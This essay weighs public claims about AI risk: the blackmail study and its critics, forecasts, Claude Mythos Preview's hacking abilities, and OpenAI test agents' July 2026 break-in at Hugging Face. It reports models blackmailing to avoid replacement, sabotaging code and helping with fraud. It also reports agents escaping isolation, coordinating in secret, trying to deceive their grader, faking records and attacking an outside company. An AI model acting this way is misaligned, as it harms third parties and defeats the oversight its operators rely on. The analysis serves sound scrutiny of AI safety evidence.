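David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, attacked the study about a year after it appeared. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he says the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result. He argues that the scenario made blackmail the only logical outcome, that the model was following instructions rather than scheming, and that nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild" since.

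Sacks was roughly right about the method. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, wrote when the study came out that the team had iterated "hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude. His remarks appear in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Lynch did not give the number 200, but his account is consistent with it. He added that the team had kept adding details to make harmful actions look like the only option. In the scenario, the chief executive was unreachable, employees had already failed to change the technology chief's mind, and the replacement was about to happen.

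The researchers had therefore disclosed the engineering themselves a year before Sacks complained about it. He was wrong that the model had only one logical choice, because it could have accepted its replacement, as a company would want its software to do.

Lynch reported that the prompts worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, which makes it less likely that they merely exploited a quirk of Claude. However, all these models learned from similar text, so their results are not independent. Another critic suspected that the behaviour was caused by a single line in the instructions about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch answered that the behaviour persisted without the line.

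The most useful check on the study came from a critic, a blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist. The blogger called it "deeply, offensively unserious work", then rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic and to give the model fewer excuses. Opus 4 still often misbehaved strategically to preserve itself, which surprised Nostalgebraist, who found this "much more alarming" than Anthropic's own results. This result is better evidence than the company's word because it came from someone who had set out to show that the experiment was silly.

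### What a stress test can show

The Federal Reserve tests whether large American banks could survive a severe recession, sometimes one with 10% unemployment, without predicting that the recession will happen. The blackmail experiment was the same kind of test. The LessWrong forum post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends it on the grounds that such research is meant to find out whether a behaviour exists and what brings it out, rather than how a model usually behaves.

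The expected number of people an AI will blackmail is the number of times it gets into such a situation multiplied by the share of those times in which it makes the threat. The experiment's 84% estimates only the second number, and only for a staged version of the situation, so it is not the chance that Claude will blackmail a customer. The LessWrong post suggests using the time it takes people to elicit a behaviour as a rough guide to how likely it is. By that measure, the "hundreds of prompts" suggest that blackmail is unlikely.

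The lack of real cases, which Sacks pointed out, is also informative. If Opus 4 had met just three real situations like the staged one and behaved as it did in the test, the chance of no blackmail would have been about 0.4%. So either such situations almost never arise, or the model behaves differently when they do, or the victims have kept quiet, as blackmail victims often do. Lynch favoured the first explanation, saying that companies in 2025 seldom let AI agents send emails or act without a person's approval. If he is right, real cases could appear as companies give agents more freedom.

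The model may also have behaved differently when it suspected a test. When researchers asked Claude to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so whatever made it believe the story may also have made it more likely to blackmail. The difference therefore does not establish that models behave worse when they think nobody is watching, as some people infer.

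Anthropic now says it has largely solved the problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace it to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and had hardly any examples of a model acting on its own with tools such as email. They think the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in science fiction might. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

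Researchers tried several remedies on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the best of these methods and used about 1/28 as much text.

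Gulf News reported that a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not attempt blackmail in any tested scenario. But Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues make this point about Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models that lacked this training.

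*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of misconduct other than blackmail that the leading models committed in experiments, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

### How to score a track record

A forecast needs an event that people can recognise, a date, and preferably a probability. Amodei gave all three when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. He said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident. People may argue about whether a model has reached that level, but it should be possible to judge the forecast by March 2029, when the four years end.

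Meteorologists grade such statements with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Amodei's figure was 75%, he will score 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25 either way. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. A forecaster who believes 75% can expect a score of about 0.19 for saying so and 0.25 for claiming to be certain.

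A forecast that something "could" happen can't be scored this way. The jobs warning has numbers and a final date, but if unemployment never reaches 10%, Amodei can reply that he only said it might. Amodei (2026) writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be one or two years away but might also be "considerably further out". He defines powerful AI in detail, but no arrival date would contradict him, so he should get no credit for the timing whenever it comes. A forecast with a date is just as hard to score if the event is unclear. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company would probably have an AI that year that could serve as "a sort of mid-level engineer". People could disagree about whether almost any programming tool met that description.

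Amodei's forecast about AI writing code took about eighteen months to come true instead of six, but it was right about the direction. Someone who had planned for AI to write most of Anthropic's code would have been well prepared, if early, while anyone who dismissed the idea after September 2025 would have been badly surprised within a year. It is sensible to allow more time for his next forecast about programming, but tripling all his dates would be a mistake, because Anthropic's models reached Level 3 for biology roughly when he had said they might.

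Skeptics of AI companies also have track records. A few days after Amodei's remarks about code, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said he expected AI to write 20–30% of code rather than 90%. He was probably closer than Amodei for code in general after six months. But he set no date, and Anthropic passed his figure long ago. IBM sells software and consulting, so he was no more disinterested than Amodei.

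The economist Bryan Caplan made himself more accountable. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, he bet that no AI would earn A's on five of six of his exams before 2029. In March OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, got an A. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, and that GPT-4 was the wolf. He had been badly wrong, but anyone could see that, and he admitted it. McCrory has also made a forecast that will be easy to check. He wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI.

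A bad score should lower trust mainly in forecasts of the same kind. If Amodei exaggerated about unemployment, that is almost no evidence about whether a model has found a flaw in a particular program. A programmer with a copy of the software can check for the flaw directly.

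## Claude Mythos Preview: a distrusted company and a threat that outsiders could test

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose abilities outsiders could check in this way. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

An attacker needs both a flaw, which is a mistake in a program that might let them in, and an exploit, which is a working way to use that flaw. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. Anthropic said that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

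Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It thought criminals would soon have a comparable model, and wanted these organisations to find and repair software flaws before then. The company promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It said it hoped to eventually offer models of this class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

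The announcement combined four claims: that Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws, that it was far better at this than earlier models, that no other model could yet do the same, and that Anthropic was right to keep it from the public. Anthropic never quite stated the third claim, but its plan depended on it, because withholding one model protects nobody if criminals can buy another that is just as good.

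Most of the evidence was in a technical post by Anthropic's own researchers, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). (Carlini is the researcher who in 2019 had thought OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 unreasonable.) The researchers tested the model on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Mythos Preview turned these flaws into working exploits 181 times, while the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

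Readers had to take much of the rest on trust. Carlini and colleagues withheld most of the details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. They admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of reports they were withholding. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes one of these reports, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company already had the same report in April. The hashes stop Anthropic from inventing discoveries afterwards, but they can't show that a reported flaw is serious or even real.

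Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and the company estimated from this that thousands of the remaining flaws were serious too. But it had been sending reviewers the reports that looked most serious, so the other reports may have been less reliable.

### "Fear-based marketing"

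Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that Anthropic's claims were unsubstantiated. She was right about the thousands of undisclosed flaws. But outsiders could read the faulty code behind the few flaws that Anthropic described in full, such as the one in OpenBSD, and the software's maintainers had accepted those reports and fixed the code.

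Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". He stood to gain if customers believed him, and a claim about Anthropic's motive doesn't show what the model could do. OpenAI has since funded its own defensive programme, Daybreak, either because it also takes the danger seriously or because it has seen that the marketing works.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that language models are overrated, gave reasons that others could check. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, he pointed out that Anthropic had made the Firefox test easier than a real attack by switching off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. He also thought that free models could do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview could, and that the model was only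 incrementally better than its predecessors. "I feel that we were played", he wrote. He still accepted the demonstration as a proof of concept and as a sign that governments needed better rules.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to a *New York Times* column that had treated the model as a terrifying surprise. He wrote that Anthropic had already credited its older model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 unknown flaws, and that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security test, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. He called that solid incremental progress. He concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

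This is close to giving Anthropic's word a likelihood ratio of 1. But Newport went further and suggested that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few tests, which required evidence of his own. He listed what looked like three independent findings. The head of the AI company Hugging Face and Stanislav Fort of the security firm AISLE each reported that small, cheap models had recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, said that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws Anthropic had described.

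One of Newport's readers noticed that the head of Hugging Face was only quoting Fort's experiment. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a professional penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), Schneier also relied mainly on that experiment when he called the model marketing hype, and he advises AISLE, the company that ran it. So Newport had one experiment, from a company that sells a competing way to find flaws.

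Marcus and Newport have less at stake, but both write for readers who enjoy seeing AI companies criticised, and Marcus has a long record of scepticism to protect. This is a reason to check their facts, and it is true that the sandbox was off.

### What Sacks conceded

David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months before, so he had more reason than most to join them. He said of Mythos that Anthropic had a pattern of scaring people, but he put this particular threat "more on the real side".

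Sacks criticized Anthropic's track record but still asked whether its warning about Mythos was plausible. Most people arguing about Mythos failed to separate their opinion of the company from their opinion of the threat. They tended to accept everything in the announcement if they trusted Anthropic and to reject everything if they disliked it.

Sacks's concession is also better evidence than his accusation. He would probably have accused Anthropic of scaring people whatever its model could do, but he had much less reason to say that one of its warnings was sound. Suppose there was a 60% chance that he would call the threat real if it was real, and a 10% chance if it was not. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the threat was real should then raise that to 40%, which is higher than Anthropic's own announcement could justify. This assumes that Sacks can tell a real threat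 from a false one, though, and he is an investor, not a security researcher. His concession does show for certain that the warning could persuade a hostile listener.

Listeners had a good reason to be persuaded that did not depend on Anthropic's honesty. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in reasoning and in writing code. Programmers everywhere had watched models get better at writing code, and a model that understands a program well enough to extend it can often find its flaws too. The claim was therefore already fairly plausible before Anthropic made it, and a listener needed less evidence from Anthropic to reach the same conclusion as Sacks.

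### The ability

Anthropic let the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In one, models had to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

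The other test is almost exactly the one a sceptic would have wanted for Arden. AISI had built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

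AISI designed the network itself and counted the failures along with the successes, so Anthropic could not have picked one lucky run out of many. Anthropic did choose which version of the model to hand over, but that choice could hide abilities but not create them. AISI also has an interest in the outcome, since a safety institute matters more when AI is dangerous. However, it would have had to falsify its results to act on that interest here, and it was candid about what the results left out.

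The simulated network had no defenders watching it and little of the protective software that companies normally run, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to get first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment.

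Even a success rate of three in ten is useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a monitored network, however, the first failed attempt might alert defenders, who could then block further attempts.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per network are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but no model had taken over the second network before.

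Within weeks of the announcement, people who had nothing to sell confirmed that the claimed ability was real against weakly defended networks.

### The leap

The test scores that Newport cited suggest steady progress, especially since Anthropic later corrected the older model's score to 74%. But the test measures neither of the skills Anthropic was boasting about, which were finding unknown flaws and taking control of computers. The model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash, which is much less demanding. The test was also becoming too easy for its scores to distinguish the best models from one another.

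Two months later, the research group Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

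This also explained why some critics had said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were equally capable. Several outside testers, including AISI at first, had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on April 7 was much stronger. The critics had read the published results correctly, but those results were for the early version.

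The clearest difference appeared in ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mythos Preview reached the most serious level of control on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two. The standard protections were on, which partly answers Marcus's complaint about the Firefox test. However, the models did not have to break out of the sandbox, and the claim that Mythos Preview can also do so comes only from Anthropic.

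The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. In April, Mozilla announced that the latest version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 "an extraordinary number", and his assessment carries some weight because he advises AISLE.

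Others thought the number overstated the model's ability. Mozilla's public notices credited only three catalogued flaws to Claude by name, although browser makers often group many flaws found in-house under one entry. Some of the 271 were weaknesses in backup defences that an attacker could not have used without another flaw. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported Mozilla's statement that it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

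The flaws were still real. Mozilla rated 180 of them highly serious, and a company has little to gain by inventing holes in its own browser, even if it likes the publicity from fixing them. The fact that an expert could have found each one is little reassurance, because no expert had. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is harder to judge. Mozilla ran Mythos Preview inside a system it had built to give the model tools and check its findings automatically, and nobody has published results for Opus 4.6 in the same system with the same budget.

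The same problem affects the wider figures. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had just received a share of $100 million to spend on looking for flaws, so the rise may come from more searching rather than a better model. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter, which saves people a lot of time.

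So Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits, but it is still unclear how much better it was at finding flaws. The company had claimed in April that the model was much better at both. In May, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and chain these into complete attacks, which is also where the evidence is strongest.

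### Whether other models could do it

AISLE ran its experiment within days of the announcement. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small models. All eight spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had presented as one of its best finds. One of the eight cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. Only one model fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and another partly explained it.

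The models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given its model a whole program and told it to look for problems, while AISLE supplied only the few lines that contained the problem and, for OpenBSD, a hint about what to look for. Fort said in the article that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit these flaws unaided, but many people who quoted it left that out.

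A reader found another weakness by giving one of the small models the FreeBSD code after its maintainers had repaired it. The model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions and published the results. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. A report from these models was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there as when it wasn't, the same ratio as Arden's warning in the earlier example. One model got every run right, so not all small models have this problem, but a programmer who relied on most of them would waste a lot of time looking for flaws that did not exist.

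Semgrep, which also sells software for finding flaws, tried something closer to Anthropic's method. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes how the company gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. When Semgrep pointed them to the right part of the file, they still mostly failed.

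Fort's main argument, that the system around a model matters more than the model, has better support than the experiment does. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how the security engineer Niels Provos built software to manage the work of Opus 4.6 and another model that anyone could buy, and used it to reproduce findings like those of Mythos Preview. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables said companies that couldn't get Mythos had run ordinary models on their own code and "freaked out anyway" at how much they found.

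Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a small data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had it scanned with Mythos Preview. He expected a long list of flaws, but the model found one minor one. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools he had used before, and called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Curl was a hard test for any new tool, because few programs have had so much scrutiny and the earlier tools had already found the easier flaws. But Fort replied in the comments on the penetration tester's essay that AISLE had scanned curl after Mythos Preview was finished and found six more flaws, all of which Mythos Preview had missed, and he cited Stenberg's own post about them.

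In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort uses such results to present AISLE as a match for Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws. He stands to gain from this claim, as Anthropic did from its own claims in April. But the six curl flaws are good evidence whatever his motives, because curl's developers decide what counts as a flaw in curl and have no stake in AISLE's sales.

Anthropic's model kept a lead at attacking whole networks, though a smaller one than the company's announcement implied. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on the first of AISI's two networks, but the newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on both.

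| Complete takeovers in AISI's tests | Mythos Preview, early version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network (32 steps) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Second network (industrial) | None | None | 3 of 10 |

The claim that only Mythos Preview had the ability was thus false for finding flaws, at least for anyone able to build a good system around a lesser model. It was true in April for building exploits. Anthropic had predicted that other models would soon have such abilities, and by December some did.

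### "Scare, hype, release"

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic said it was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, with safeguards added. Separate AI systems checked for requests about hacking, among other subjects, and passed them to a weaker model. Only approved defenders could use Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

Marcus took this as a confession. News reports, such as Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, had summed up April's decision as Anthropic considering the model too dangerous to release. Two months after that decision, the company was selling it. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus noted that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement. He described the routine as "Scare, hype, release" and traced it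 back to GPT-2.

He is right that Anthropic benefited from the warning. But the release is poor evidence that the warning was false. Anthropic had said in April that it meant to release such models once it had safeguards, so the June release was to be expected whether Anthropic believed its warning or had made it up. Dropping the restrictions altogether would have been better evidence, because a sincere company would be unlikely to do that two months after calling the ability a danger to national security.

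The peaceful two months are also weak evidence, because hardly anyone outside the partner organisations could use Mythos Preview during that time. The period after GPT-5.5 came out is more informative, because a model that could take over a weakly defended network was on public sale and no catastrophe followed. This counts against the most frightening newspaper predictions, including that criminals everywhere would soon be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had not predicted that, though it had warned that attacks could become much more frequent and destructive.

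The better question in June was whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get round them without finding a method that worked on every request. It also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. That admission was not in its interest, so it is more credible than the company's praise for its own safeguards. (Anthropic's customers were angrier about other restrictions on Fable 5, as *Behold Mythos!* describes.)

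### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping attackers work faster, more persistently, more cheaply and on a larger scale. But the agency added that the attackers had used no new weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. They were combining hacking software, originally written for testing defences, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

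Both sides of the spring's argument could quote this. Anthropic had warned that AI would make attacks more frequent, and they became more frequent. Its critics had said that publicly available models were already dangerous enough, and the NCSC blamed those models. The NCSC did not report a flood of attacks through previously unknown flaws, and the ability to find such flaws was what made Mythos Preview special. Attackers who can quickly try a great many systems don't need new flaws if enough of those systems are poorly secured.

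The NCSC sells no models, so it is a more credible source than anyone in the April debate. But it learns of attacks mainly from victims' reports, and victims are least likely to notice attacks that exploit unknown flaws.

A week later, the evidence on what the best models could do grew much stronger. AISI had spent five months building a harder network with the NCSC's help. The network followed many practices that security experts recommend and had no planted flaws. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, at a typical cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

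The network still had no defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more access than AISI had intended. AISI also tested them with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The NCSC warned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks. In April, AISI could confirm such an ability only against weak defences, and only in a model that Anthropic was withholding. By December, two models from another company had gone well beyond that.

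### Whether Anthropic was right to withhold it

No test can settle this question, because nobody can observe what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview in April. The case for withholding it rests on its exploits. Anthropic had thousands of reports of flaws, almost none of which had been fixed, and a model that could turn flaws into working attacks far more often than any model on sale. If others had been able to buy the model that day, they could have looked for the same flaws. The delay gave Mozilla time to fix 271 of them before the public got even a version with safeguards.

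Restricting access to the model had drawbacks. The organisations that Anthropic chose were mostly large, and smaller ones had to protect themselves with weaker models. Choosing who got the best defensive tool also gave Anthropic a kind of power, and the chosen companies became paying customers once their free credits ran out. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for the work in the medium term. Fort worried that the emphasis on one restricted model would discourage other organisations from using the AI tools they could already get.

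It is also unclear how much Anthropic sacrificed by withholding the model. It gave up two months of public sales, but it was short of computing power. Even in June, it planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity. If it could not have served many customers in April, it lost little revenue by waiting, and the attention was worth a great deal. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, though the decision could still be right.

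Withholding Mythos from the public for two months was a reasonable precaution. The public lost little by going without one model for that long, the model could build attacks that others could not, and the flaws were real and still unpatched. There is no good evidence that the precaution prevented any particular attack. The attackers of autumn 2026 did not need Mythos, because they used old weaknesses and cheap models that no company could withdraw.

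Such a delay also gains little time. The NCSC expects abilities like those AISI measured in December to reach open models during 2027. It advises disconnecting anything that does not need to be online and patching the rest within hours.

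## The Hugging Face break-in and other dangers that companies had reason to play down

In July 2026, four months before the NCSC's warning about criminals, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company nobody had told them to attack. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own, using software tools. Programmers use Hugging Face's website to share AI models and data.

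Because OpenAI had not predicted the attack, outsiders have to judge whether it described its own accident accurately, rather than whether a forecast came true. The company had reasons both to exaggerate what had happened and to play it down.

### Three accounts of the break-in

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The company said that an AI system had broken into part of its network and run the attack from beginning to end. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

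Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

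OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

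| | Hugging Face (July 16) | OpenAI (July 21 to 28) | METR (August 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An AI system of unknown origin | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model | About 700 of OpenAI's agents |
| Apparent motive | Not stated | To obtain the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Damage | Some internal data and several credentials | Also four accounts on other services | Not investigated |
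| Who noticed | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Both companies' security teams | Not investigated |

The difference over motive is larger than it looks. Some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one of them began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of the first message on the board, they had worked out how to produce answers the test would accept. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers and disqualify cheats, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have just submitted their answers.

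OpenAI had written in July that the models were pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal". That description is compatible with METR's findings, and OpenAI had called its own findings preliminary. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that some agents did want the solutions to particular tasks, and that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But a reader of OpenAI's statement would have pictured something like a student stealing an answer sheet, while METR described hundreds of agents organising to defeat the system that graded them.

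The scale of the attack was also unclear at first. OpenAI's July statement named two models but did not say how many agents were running on them. Some reports said there had been two agents, including the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face had earlier described a "swarm", which was more accurate, although it knew less about the attacker than OpenAI did.

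The accounts are hardest to reconcile on who noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that sources told Reuters OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after the attack was over. OpenAI did not say when it made the discovery, so both versions could be true if its team found the traces afterwards. Many readers of OpenAI's statement would have assumed that it caught its agents while the attack was under way.

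### How independent the investigation was

METR's report is the best evidence about what the agents did, but OpenAI influenced what it covered. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreed questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage went and the quality of its own inquiry. OpenAI could also remove anything not already public. METR wrote that, apart from the cuts it had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

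METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 for the investigation. It also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Still, investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to soften their criticism, so any error in such a report will probably favour the company.

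The investigators had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work, more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also faked small parts of about 7% of the records, in what seem to have been trials of a method for hiding their cheating. METR's figures are therefore approximate, but no plausible error could explain the difference between 700 agents and two.

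According to OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, agents had already used the same internal software to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. Somebody at OpenAI presumably noticed the outage, but METR had not agreed to examine whether anybody understood its cause before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether it was an advertisement

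Some people thought the story was publicity. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". The programmer Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether this was the first known runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt".

The order of events makes it very unlikely that OpenAI staged the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in and went to the authorities before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. To stage it, OpenAI would have had to plan a possible crime against a business partner and then let the victim announce it first without naming OpenAI.

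Hugging Face has interests too. It hosts models that anyone can download, and it said in its disclosure that it had used one of these to investigate the attack because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was also quick to say that there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies were working together by then, so his word on OpenAI's intentions deserves less weight. But admitting a break-in hurts a company that stores other people's data, so Hugging Face's report that the attack happened is credible.

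A more careful version of the charge accepts that the attack was real but says that OpenAI described it in a flattering way. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, had called Anthropic's claims about Mythos unsubstantiated in April. In an interview excerpted by the AI Now Institute, she says that OpenAI simply neglected basic precautions, and that talk of rogue models lets the company escape responsibility and makes its products look "extremely powerful and unstoppable".

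OpenAI's announcement gives her some support. As well as admitting that the company's AI was responsible for the break-in, it mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", said that security teams need advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and encouraged them to apply for access to OpenAI's.

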